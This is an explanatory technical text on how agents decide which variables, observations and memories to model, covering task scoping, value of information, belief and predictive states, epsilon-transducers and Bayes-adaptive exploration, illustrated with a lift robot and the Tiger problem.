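A playroom example illustrates different kinds of irrelevance. The room contains a thermostat, a bell, a music player and a toy monkey that cries out if the agent rings the bell while music is playing. A button starts the music but works only when the lights are on, and a switch controls the lights. The music is already playing, and the goal is to make the monkey cry out. The temperature is trivially irrelevant because no chain of actions and preconditions connects it to the goal from any start state. The music and the lights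 are conditionally irrelevant because they would matter if the room were silent at the start. The music is causally linked: the monkey responds to the bell only while music is playing, but the music is already on and no relevant action changes it. The lights are causally masked because they could affect the goal only through the music. The planner can drop all three variables.

### Guarantees and experiments

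Two theorems support the method. The first, soundness, is that any plan in the reduced model also works in the full model from the same start state, with the relevant variables taking the same values along the way. The second is that the reduced model contains every optimal plan if each goal variable is either relevant or causally linked.

The proof of the second theorem takes a plan in the full model and deletes every action that does not change a relevant variable. The remaining actions still work because their preconditions depend on relevant variables, which the deleted actions never changed, and on causally linked ones, which keep their suitable starting values. If a deletion changes which member of a group the agent can use, as with hunting and gathering, the proof substitutes another member with the same cost and relevant effects. Every action has a positive cost, so the shortened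 plan costs less. An optimal plan therefore cannot contain an action that changes no relevant variable.

One set of experiments used a simplified Minecraft world with about 4.8 × 10¹³⁵ states and 29 actions. The agent began with three blocks of wool and a diamond axe. Depending on the task, it had to dye the wool with blue flowers, turn wood into planks, or do both and build a bed. The last column includes the time spent on scoping.

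| Task | States after scoping | Actions after scoping | Planning time without scoping | Planning time with scoping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye the wool | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 168 s | 5.1 s |
| Make planks | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 13 | 16 s | 8.2 s |
| Build the bed | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 16 | 3,450 s | 212 s |

Scoping made planning about 33 times faster for the wool, 16 times faster for the bed and twice as fast for the planks. Fishman and colleagues report that a later version of the method cut search time in Minecraft by a factor of 75. In those tests, the planner could not find an optimal plan for the bed from the full model, but after scoping it found one in under three minutes.

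In the playroom experiments, scoping saved more planning time as the experimenters added irrelevant switches and buttons. Planning time rose from 8.4 to 38.7 seconds without scoping, but only from 6.9 to 8.5 seconds with it. Scoping helps less on problems with little irrelevant detail. It found nothing to prune in Gripper, a simple test domain, and on one delivery problem it raised the total time from 10.6 to 13.4 seconds.

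### Side effects and uncertain actions

A variable that is safe to drop at the start may matter later. Suppose the playroom goal also requires darkness, and the light switch also cuts power to the music player. A planner that had dropped the music would treat ringing the bell before or after turning off the lights as equivalent, but the monkey stays silent if the lights go off first. Step 3 of task scoping prevents this mistake, provided the model lists the switch's effect on the music. The switch is relevant because it changes the lights, and because it also changes the music, the music is no longer guaranteed.

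The reduced model is also valid only for the start state it was built from. A robot that knows the lift is working can leave the lift's condition out of today's plan, but it must check again tomorrow. The robot in the original example doesn't know whether the lift works, so it must include the lift's condition even in today's plan.

Actions with uncertain outcomes cause a further problem. Suppose that ringing the bell occasionally stops the music before the monkey cries out. A deterministic model that lists only the usual effect would still drop the music and the button, so the planner would have no way to recover. Listing the rare effect would make the music relevant again, but the theorems cover only fixed sequences of actions, and this agent needs a policy that responds to what happens. Kumar, Fishman and colleagues proposed a version for Markov decision processes, without proofs or experiments,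 in *Task Scoping for Efficient Planning in Open Worlds (Student Abstract)*. Their version drops variables that do not affect the optimal value in any state that an optimal policy would reach from the start.

*SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), a paper on planning business processes, documents a similar failure in a different pruning method. The planner solves a simplified version of the problem and then considers only the actions that look helpful in that solution. This can make it miss a plan even when actions are deterministic. When actions have several possible outcomes, it can also wrongly mark an outcome as a dead end and return a plan that stops there, even though a solution exists. The paper's fix is to search again from that outcome without pruning.

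### Learned pruning

Recent work on robots still uses provably safe pruning where the problem allows it. *Task and Motion Planning in Hierarchical 3D Scene Graphs* (2024) removes places from a robot's map when no action other than moving could use them, and proves that a solvable problem stays solvable. Other researchers train a neural network to score how likely a plan is to need each object. Removing the low-scoring objects can shrink the problem far more, but may remove an object the plan needs.

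*Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025) describes Flax, a planner that tries to recover needed objects that a neural network has discarded. Flax first keeps only the objects with high scores, then solves a version of the task with some rules relaxed and restores any object that appears in that rough solution. In one example, the network had discarded a position that the robot had to pass through, and Flax restored it because it appeared in the rough solution.

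Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, trace many of the remaining errors to training. Earlier networks learned from plans found with every object present, but in use the planner receives only the objects the network has kept. Their system, iFlax, trains the network on plans found in problems that the network itself has pruned. When the planner fails, iFlax can add missing objects, rebuild the set from a relaxed solution, or return to a smaller set and expand it more cautiously. On mazes with movable obstacles, iFlax cut the failure rate by 80 per cent and planning time by 57 per cent compared with Flax.

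Language models can also prune planning tasks, using the names of objects and actions as clues. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, had GPT-5 remove apparently irrelevant objects, actions and predicates from 175 planning tasks before the planner expanded them into specific actions. In a purchasing and transport domain, the number of specific actions fell from about 385,000 to 17,000 and the average solving time from 696 to 28 seconds. But 36 of the 175 pruned tasks yielded no valid plan for the original task. The planner solved 161 tasks without pruning and 139 with it, including ten that it could not solve otherwise.

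Even a valid plan can be worse than the one the full model would have allowed. In an air travel task, GPT-5 correctly removed three people who did not need to go anywhere, but it also cut the number of aircraft from 24 to 11 and fuel levels from seven to two. The planner could still reach the goal without the spare aircraft, but at a higher plan cost. Across the travel tasks that the planner solved with both the full and the reduced model, the average plan cost rose from 457 to 493.

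## Finding what carries evidence about the hidden state and the past

If the designer searched only for causes, the robot's model would leave out the lamp, even though the robot gets more reward when it reads the lamp. The designer therefore also needs to search for the observations worth reading and the parts of the past worth remembering.

### Value of information

The value of information of a feature X is the gain in the best achievable expected utility when the agent can observe X before deciding:

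VoI(X) = max over π of E[U], with X observed − max over π of E[U], with X unobserved

In the lift example, the lamp's value of information is 7.76 − 6 = 1.76, and the wall colour's is zero. Seeing the lift's condition directly would be worth 8.8 − 6 = 2.8. No sensor can be worth more than that, because the lift's condition is the only uncertainty that affects the robot's payoff. The robot should not stop to read the lamp if the delay itself reduces its payoff by more than 1.76 per trip.

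### d-separation and requisite observations

Calculating a value of information takes probabilities and payoffs. A designer who has only a diagram can still rule out some observations with a test called d-separation. A path here is any route along the arrows from one feature to another, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of known features blocks a path if either of these holds somewhere along it:

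- A feature in Z is the middle of a chain (A → W → B) or a fork (A ← W → B).
- Two arrows meet head to head (A → W ← B), and neither W nor anything downstream of W is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two features, it d-separates them. Anyone who knows Z then learns nothing about one feature from the other.

The path from the lamp to the payoff is a fork with the lift's condition in the middle. The robot doesn't know that condition, so the path is open. Inspecting the lift would block the path, and the lamp would then give the robot no further evidence about the payoff. The second rule explains why the wall colour matters if the electrician wired the lamp backwards in blue corridors. Arrows from the wall colour and the lift's condition then meet at the lamp, so seeing the lamp opens the path between the colour and the condition.

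An observation is requisite if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, it is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect. For a single decision, an observation that is not requisite has zero value of information whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Everitt and colleagues prove that the test is also complete in this case, meaning that every requisite observation has positive value under some choice of probabilities and payoffs. To test a feature that the agent doesn't yet observe, the designer first adds an arrow from the feature to the decision. This is allowed only if the decision does not affect the feature.

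Earlier researchers had shown that the test never rejects a useful observation. The other half needed a separate proof because an open path shows only that an observation may be evidence about the utility, and evidence does not always change the best choice. For example, when the stairs earn −5, the lamp is still requisite, but observing it is worth nothing. Unlike the tests for control, this test does not require the arrows to represent causes.

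### The grade-prediction example

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In the assumed diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these.

High school is requisite because an open path runs from it through education to the grade. Gender is not requisite, so the model can drop it. Race affects grades in this diagram, but it has no value of information either, because observing the school blocks the only path from race to the grade. If the university hid the school from the model, that path would open and race would have value of information.

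A feature with no value of information can still influence the decision. A model that relies on a student's school would often make a different prediction if the student's race had led them to a different school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and treat it as a sign that the objective rewards unfair predictions. Hiding the school removes the incentive, but the model would then benefit from any other input that correlated with race.

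### Why features cannot be judged one at a time

Suppose the corridor has a second lamp that always copies the first. A robot that reads one lamp gains nothing from reading the other, so each has zero value given the other. A designer who removed all zero-value features at once would remove both and lose 1.76 per trip.

The opposite mistake is to keep only features that are useful alone. Suppose the lift has two small lights instead of the lamps. The first is on or off at random, with equal probability. The second matches the first if the lift works and differs from it if the lift is broken. An agent that sees both lights can tell for certain whether the lift works, but either light alone carries no evidence, because it is on half the time whether or not the lift works.

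| What the robot observes | Best expected payoff | Gain over observing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 7.76 | 1.76 |
| The lamp and an exact copy | 7.76 | 1.76 |
| The lamp and a similar lamp with independent errors | 7.776 | 1.776 |
| The first light only | 6 | 0 |
| The second light only | 6 | 0 |
| Both lights | 8.8 | 2.8 |

The similar lamp with independent errors adds only 0.016, because when the two lamps disagree, the chance that the lift works is 0.692, just under the threshold of 0.7. The lamp is still requisite. The diagram test can't distinguish an observation worth 0.016 from one worth 2.8, and Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation.

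A safer procedure starts with all the observations, removes one that adds nothing to the rest, and recalculates before removing another. It never lowers the payoff, but it may not find the smallest set. Suppose the robot has both lights and a gauge that shows the lift's condition. If the designer removes the gauge first, both lights have to stay, but if the designer removes one light first, the other becomes useless and can also be removed, leaving only the gauge.

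*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) also uses signals that are useful only in combination. It describes how to construct a case where a requisite observation has positive value. The agent earns 1 if it reports a hidden bit correctly and 0 otherwise. It can recover the bit by combining all its signals with exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Without the requisite observation, it cannot recover the bit from the remaining signals.

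### Several decisions and limited memory

Remembering something means an earlier observation is available to a later decision, so a diagram can represent a memory as an arrow from the observation to the decision. The designer can then test memories in the same way as fresh observations, but has to repeat the test after each deletion. Suppose a robot consults a map to decide which wall to photograph, then looks at the photograph before choosing a route. The photograph has no bearing on the payoff. At first the map seems requisite for the choice of wall, because a chain runs from the map through the photograph and the route to the payoff. Deleting the arrow from the photograph to the route breaks that chain, so the designer can then delete the arrow from the map to the choice of wall.

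This procedure always ends with the same diagram, whatever the order of deletion. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that it is complete for any number of decisions if the diagram is soluble, meaning that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Agents that remember everything satisfy this condition, and so do some that forget. The result does not cover memories of the agent's own past choices. The test can mark such a memory as requisite when it has no value, since an agent that always makes the same optimal choice at a given decision doesn't need to record that choice.

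Agents with little memory often forget something important, and then the theorem does not apply. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study a proposed test for these cases in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. They prove that some of the test's conditions are necessary, but it is still unknown whether the others are.

A designer who doesn't yet know the payoffs may want to know the most that a piece of information could matter. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines the information's value as the largest possible ratio, over all non-negative payoffs, of the best average payoff with the information to the best average payoff without it. In one example, a buyer considers a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Buying a good car and declining a lemon are each worth 1, and the two mistakes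 are worth 0. An uninformed buyer gets 0.5 on average, and a buyer who has the car inspected gets 1. No other payoffs give a larger ratio, so the value of inspection is 2.

This worst-case value is hard to compute. Deciding whether the value of perfect information is at least a given ratio is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although a proposed answer is easy to check. The same problem for the value of recall, which compares a forgetful agent with one that remembers everything it has seen and done, belongs to a class in which even checking an answer can be intractable. The value of perfect information is easier to compute when each group of situations the agent cannot tell apart is small.

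### Belief states

An agent with a long history can avoid testing every memory separately by computing a summary of the whole history. For a POMDP, the standard summary is the belief state, which gives each hidden state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all states s, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a leads to s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

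Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four squares. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, but an agent that would leave the row stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three identical squares. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares from west to east. After a second such move, it gives the last square a probability of 0.736, so it has good evidence about where it is even though every square it has seen looks the same.

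The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no information about the current hidden state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the current belief determines the expected reward of any action. The agent can therefore treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and an optimal policy for that process is optimal for the original problem.

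The agent needs to keep more than the most probable state. A robot that gives the lift a 60 per cent chance of working and one that gives it an 80 per cent chance both consider it more likely to work than not, but the first should take the stairs and the second should take the lift. The update assumes the agent knows T and O. If it doesn't, its summary must also retain evidence about the laws of its environment.

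### The Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, the agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

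Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 / 0.15, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. One sound from each side therefore cancels out, in any order. The sounds affect the odds only through how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

| Left sounds minus right sounds | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Chance that the next sound comes from the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
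|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.745 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.829 | 6.7 |

Ten listens can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. The number of times the agent hears the tiger on the left minus the number of times it hears it on the right can only be an even number from −10 to 10. An agent that keeps only this difference therefore needs 11 classes instead of 1,024 and loses no evidence about where the tiger is.

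An agent that only has to act well can merge still more. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for a long horizon, which is to listen until one side leads by two and then open the other door, so the agent never needs to count past two. If listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the lead has to reach five, so an agent with a worse sensor needs more memory. For some other problems, no finite memory is enough for optimal behaviour, even with only two hidden states.

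### Predictive states

A belief state refers to hidden states, which the agent never sees and may not know how to define. It can also include distinctions that never affect the agent's observations. A predictive state avoids both problems by listing the probabilities of future observations under each possible course of action. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) states that an agent that knows the expected outcome of every experiment it could perform knows everything there is to know about the system's state.

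The full list of predictions is infinite, but a few of them often determine the rest. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2004) define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left". A test succeeds if the agent gets those observations when it takes those actions. They arrange the success probabilities in an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test. If the table has rank k, every other column is a weighted sum of k columns, whose tests are called core tests.

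The Tiger problem has two core tests. Let L be the chance that the next sound comes from the left and R the chance that it comes from the right. The chance of hearing two lefts in a row is then 0.8725 L − 0.1275 R. At the start, L and R are both 0.5, so this chance is 0.3725. Dividing it by 0.5, the chance of the first left, gives a 0.745 chance that a second left follows. This matches the table, and the calculation doesn't refer to the tiger. Singh and colleagues use the same division to update a predictive state after any action and observation.

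A predictive state is enough for control if the observations include the reward, because it then determines the expected reward of any plan, including plans that respond to later observations. It also never needs more numbers than a belief state, since Singh and colleagues prove that a POMDP with k hidden states has at most k core tests. Some systems have a finite set of core tests, but no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce them. The weights in a predictive model can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP.

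### Causal states and the epsilon-transducer

Two histories with the same predictive state lead to the same predictions, so a model can put them in one class. Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics, calls these classes causal states. The name is misleading, because the states group pasts by what they predict and do not identify causes. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) begins with processes that the observer only watches. Two pasts of such a process belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the transitions between them form a model called the epsilon-machine. Its states predict as well as the entire past does, and they store the least information of any partition of pasts that does so.

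Their Even Process shows that remembering a fixed number of recent observations can be insufficient for the best prediction. It produces a random string of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. After an odd number of 1s, the next symbol must be 1. After an even number, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an observer remembers only the last hundred symbols and all of them are 1s, it can't tell which case applies. Tracking only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even is enough to give the right probabilities every time, so two causal states predict better than any fixed window.

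Barnett and Crutchfield condition predictions on future inputs, which for an agent are its actions. Two histories of actions and observations are equivalent if, for every future sequence of actions, they give the same probabilities for the observations that follow. The resulting model is the epsilon-transducer. The current state, action and observation determine its next state, so an agent can update the state at each step. In the Tiger problem, the states are the possible differences between the numbers of left and right sounds heard since the agent last opened a door.

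### The smallest predictive model

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, connect this construction to bisimulation. They want small simulated worlds for testing AI agents, which must give the right probabilities of outcomes for any sequence of actions an agent might try. They prove that merging a model's states preserves these probabilities and keeps the transitions well defined exactly when the merging is a bisimulation, with outcomes in place of rewards. Starting from a model that remembers the entire history and merging as many states as possible in this way produces the epsilon-transducer.

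The starting point can also be any other predictive model, meaning one whose state carries no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. Two designers might assume different hidden states behind the same observations and compute beliefs over them. Rosas and colleagues prove that both sets of beliefs reduce to the same epsilon-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model. An agent can learn nothing beyond this model through its own actions and observations. It takes a separate proof to establish whether a competent agent must have such a memory.

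Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 × 10⁹, possible orders. They propose that the robot count the red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle instead of tracking the full order, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. These counts predict the next colour during the first pass through the deck. But when the first card comes round again, the robot can predict its colour only if it remembers the order in which the colours appeared. With seven red cards and six black ones, a model that is right about every future needs 3,431 states, which is about twenty times their estimate but still a tiny fraction of the number of possible orders.

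A simulator can be smaller than any predictive model, because it may use facts that the agent cannot know. A simulator of the Tiger problem needs only two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right. The epsilon-transducer needs infinitely many, because the difference between the number of times the tiger has been heard on the left and on the right can grow without limit.

Bisimulation merges only states that behave identically, so it misses subtler redundancy and doesn't always find the smallest simulator. Rosas and colleagues show that a designer can remove the remaining redundancy by allowing negative "probabilities" inside the model. The outcomes still have ordinary probabilities, but the internal states no longer describe situations the world could be in, and the designer can't run the simulation as a sequence of such states. The smallest model may therefore be impossible to interpret.

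Even the epsilon-transducer discards information that some questions about the past require. When the agent in the Tiger problem opens a door, the tiger moves at random, so earlier sounds no longer help predict anything and the model returns to its starting state. An investigator who wants to know why the agent opened the wrong door still needs those sounds. For such questions, Rosas and colleagues propose retrodictive beliefs, which are probabilities of earlier hidden states given everything that happened afterwards. A designer who expects to investigate failures should plan for these questions from the start, so that the model or a separate log keeps the evidence needed to answer them.

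## Keeping evidence about how the world works

When an agent does not know the laws of its environment, an event that no longer affects the physical situation can still be evidence about what the agent's actions will do next time.

Suppose the lamp beside the lift is broken, so the robot can learn about the lift only by riding it. The lift's reliability, θ, is the probability that it works on any given trip, regardless of what happened on earlier trips. A mechanic resets the lift each night, so yesterday's breakdown has no effect on today's ride. But the robot does not know θ, and the breakdown is evidence that θ is low.

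### Counting successes and failures

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) gives each possible θ a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a / (a + b). Bayes' rule adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure. Suppose the robot starts with Beta(8, 2), which is the belief it would have if it had considered every θ equally likely and then seen seven successes and one failure. The mean is the chance that the next ride works, so on a single trip the lift is better than the stairs only if the mean is above 0.7.

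| Rides so far | Belief | Estimated reliability | Value of the next ride | Better choice for one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 6 | lift |
| One failure | Beta(8, 3) | 0.727 | 4.55 | lift |
| Two failures | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 3.33 | stairs |
| Two failures, one success | Beta(9, 4) | 0.692 | 3.85 | stairs |
| Two failures, two successes | Beta(10, 4) | 0.714 | 4.29 | lift |

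The robot has to remember the first failure, even though that failure changes neither the physical situation nor the robot's next choice. If it forgot each failure once the mechanic had reset the lift, its estimate would never fall below 0.727, and it would keep riding a lift that failed every day.

The estimate alone is not enough either. A second robot with the belief Beta(80, 20) also estimates the reliability at 0.8, but two failures lower its estimate only to 0.784, so it should keep riding. Similarly, an agent that stores only its best guess of a coin's chance of landing heads cannot tell how far the next toss should move that guess (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*). The paper distinguishes an agent's situational state, which summarises its current circumstances, such as the robot's position, from its epistemic state, which holds what it has learned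 about the environment, such as the robot's two counts.

If the reliability θ is constant, the counts of successes and failures are a sufficient statistic for it. Any sequence of s successes and f failures has probability θ^s × (1 − θ)^f, so the order provides no evidence about θ.

### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

An agent can plan with such counts by treating them as part of the state. Michael Duff's 2002 thesis, *Optimal Learning*, develops this idea as the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its states, called hyperstates, combine the physical state with the agent's belief about the laws. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the hyperstate is a sufficient statistic for the whole process, so the agent can use the ordinary methods for Markov decision processes.

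When the unknown laws are transition probabilities, the belief can consist of a count φ(s, a, s′) for each state, action and next state. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. *A Bayesian Model Combination-based approach to Active Malware Analysis* (2022) gives the equation for the value of a hyperstate, which in this notation is:

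V(s, φ) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ (φ(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)) V(s′, φ′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. N(s, a) is the total count for action a in state s, and φ′ is φ with the count for the observed transition increased by 1. In this equation, an action therefore both moves the agent to a new physical state and changes what the agent knows.

The robot starts every trip from the same place, so its hyperstate is just the pair (a, b). With n trips left and p = a / (a + b), the equation becomes:

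V(n, a, b) = max of
- stairs: 4 + V(n − 1, a, b)
- lift: 20p − 10 + p V(n − 1, a + 1, b) + (1 − p) V(n − 1, a, b + 1)

Taking the stairs leaves the counts unchanged, while each lift ride adds 1 to one of them. A policy that solves the equation makes the best trade-off between earning reward now and learning for later, but only relative to the agent's initial belief, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes. A robot that started with Beta(2, 8) would estimate the lift's reliability at 0.2 and might never try it.

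The equation is easy to solve for the robot, which can reach only 5,151 pairs of counts in 100 trips. Larger problems are much harder. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 counts, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. If the physical state is also hidden, the agent needs a second set of counts for how observations depend on states, as *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes. The robot would need this second set if someone replaced the lamp with one of unknown accuracy.

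### When the laws drift

If the lift wears out or a mechanic improves it, recent rides are better evidence than old ones. The robot can allow for this by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome. Suppose it starts from Beta(8, 2) and sees two failures followed by two successes. Its estimate is then 0.715, so it should take the lift. If the successes come first, the estimate is 0.679, so it should take the stairs. If the lift's reliability were constant, the robot would not need to discount the counts, and its estimate would be 0.714 in either order.

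Dates matter too if the reliability changes with time rather than with use. A failure last winter is weaker evidence than one yesterday, and if a mechanic replaced the motor in March, the robot needs to know which failures came before that. (A proof discussed later shows that competent agents must track such changes of regime.)

A robot that stores only the totals cannot discover that it was wrong to assume constant reliability. Ten successes followed by ten failures suggest that something broke, but they give the same totals as ten of each in random order. The totals are sufficient only for choosing among the laws the robot already considers possible. A designer who is unsure whether reliability is constant should therefore keep some record of order, such as separate counts for each month.

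### Incomplete learning and the value of experiments

After two failures, a robot that considers only the next trip takes the stairs. Climbing the stairs provides no evidence about the lift, so the belief stays at Beta(8, 4) and the robot takes the stairs on every later trip. Yet under that belief, θ still has a 43 per cent chance of being above 0.7. If θ is really 0.9, the lift is worth 8 per trip, and the robot loses 4 on every trip by taking the stairs. This is incomplete learning, in which an agent settles on a choice before it has learned enough to know whether the choice is right, and the choice prevents it from learning more.

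The robot can escape by treating a ride as an experiment. At Beta(8, 4), the next ride has an expected loss of 0.67 relative to the stairs. One success would raise the estimate only to 0.692, and the robot would still prefer the stairs for a single trip, so a robot that looked only one ride ahead would conclude that the experiment was worthless. A second success would raise the estimate to 0.714 and make the lift the better choice.

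Suppose the robot rides the lift until it has two successes or one failure, then uses the lift for good after two successes and the stairs for good after a failure. The test rides lose 0.77 on average compared with taking the stairs. The chance of two successes is 0.46, and in that case each later trip gains an average of 0.29 over the stairs. The plan therefore comes out ahead of always taking the stairs, on average, if the robot has at least eight trips left, including the test rides. Over 100 trips it gains about 12. The optimal policy gains at least as much, since it also lets the robot switch later.

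Lu and colleagues discuss harder cases of delayed information, which researchers call deep exploration. In one example, an agent has to move forward at every step of a long chain to find out whether the reward at the end is 0 or 1. The agent has only one bit to learn, but if it explores by taking occasional random actions, its regret grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Even a Bayes-optimal agent can stop learning too soon if it discounts future rewards. After a long run of failures, another ride is almost 14 worse than taking the stairs, while the chance that the lift is worth using is close to zero. At some point the robot's best choice is to give up, and it then never gets a reason to reconsider. Any lift with a reliability below 1 could produce such a run by bad luck. Drift gives the robot a reason to try again later, because old failures become weaker evidence over time.

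### Actions that confirm a false belief

The robot in the lift example at least considers it possible that the lift is reliable. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) analyse agents who may assign zero probability to the true causal model. These agents choose interventions, observe some of the results and update their beliefs. Like the Bayes-adaptive agent, they value each action by adding its immediate payoff to the discounted value of acting later with better information.

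A steady state is a belief and an action such that the action is optimal given the belief, and what the agent observes after taking it never changes the belief. For example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect. Skipping the ritual once would refute their belief, but they expect a payoff of 9 from performing it and 0 from skipping it. They also see no value in the test, because they are already certain of the result.

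An agent calculates the value of an experiment from its own beliefs, so an agent that is certain of a false law sees no point in the experiment that would refute it. It can learn the truth only if the action it already prefers has an unexpected result. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects hunters to reduce the number of snakes and does not consider that people might breed them for the money. In the paper, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. The bounty leads to more snakes and a payoff of −5, so the governor revises their world model and withdraws the bounty.

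Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour always reaches a steady state if outcomes are deterministic and the true model is among those the agent can fall back on. This is because each change of belief rules out at least one model, and there are finitely many models. The steady state may still rest on a false belief, as the tribe's does.

When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle. In another of their examples, an agent chooses left or right and considers two models. Under one model, right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and under the other the figures are reversed. Both actually succeed half the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, the results increasingly favour the model on which left is better, so it switches to left. The same then happens with left, and the agent keeps switching forever. A separate record of how often each action succeeded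 would eventually show that neither model fits, but a belief divided between the two models does not contain that information.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects it has overlooked something. The agent assigns each action a probability of producing a result it cannot explain, and assigns a value to such a discovery. Unfamiliar actions then become attractive mainly when familiar ones give poor results, so the tribe would still have little reason to skip a ritual that seems to work. The paper does not explain how an agent should arrive at these numbers. If the designer can name a plausible alternative law, it is simpler to give that law some probability from the start and keep the evidence that bears on it.

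### Deciding which laws are worth learning

An agent cannot test everything, and much of what it could learn would not improve its decisions. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which a television showing noise distracts a curious agent, because there is always something new to learn about the noise.

The designer has to make two separate choices. The environment proxy is the part of the environment about which the agent tries to retain information. The learning target is what the agent actively tries to find out. For the lift robot, the proxy could be θ and the target could be whether θ is above 0.7. Learning the exact value of θ would take infinitely many bits, but under the initial belief Beta(8, 2), learning whether it is above 0.7 takes only 0.71 bits.

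The proxy usually has to contain more information than the target. A robot that stored only its confidence that θ is above 0.7 could not calculate how much to lower that confidence after the next failure. Lu and colleagues argue that, for this reason, agents that retain information only about which policy is best use data inefficiently.

Their main theorem shows what makes a good target. If the agent's uncertainty about the target χ never increases, its regret over T steps satisfies:

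Regret(agent) ≤ √( I(χ; E) × Σ Γ ) + Regret(target policy)

I(χ; E) is the number of bits about the environment E that the agent must learn to identify the target. The information ratio, Γ, is the square of the reward the agent expects to give up at a step, divided by the information it gains per step. The sum runs over all T steps. The last term is the regret the agent would still have if it knew the target and acted on it. A modest target requires fewer bits but may increase the last term.

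In one experiment, Lu and colleagues give an agent 1,000 steps and 5,000 options, whose average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best option would take about 12.3 bits of information, and the agent does not have time to try every option even once. It can instead look for the first option on the list whose average reward is within ε of the best. For ε = 0.1, this takes at most about 4.8 bits, according to their bound. The agent uses Thompson sampling, meaning it draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. Over 200 simulations, average regret fell rapidly as ε increased from zero, then rose again as the agent began to settle for poor options.

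An agent's regret also depends on how it looks for its target. In another experiment, exactly one of 128 options gives the full reward, and the agent can also test groups of options. Repeatedly halving the candidates finds the right one in seven tests. Standard Thompson sampling never tests a group, because testing a group cannot be the best action in any environment. An agent that chose actions with a low information ratio did test groups, and had much less regret over 100 runs.

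### Letting the agent choose its target

In those experiments the designer specified the target by hand. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent calculate it. At each step the agent looks for a target action Ã that minimises:

L(Ã) = I(E; Ã) + β × E[ (r(A\*) − r(Ã))² ]

The first term is the number of bits the agent needs to identify the target action. The second is the expected squared difference between the average reward r of the best action A\* and that of the target action, given the history so far. The designer chooses only β, which sets how heavily lost reward is weighted relative to ease of learning.

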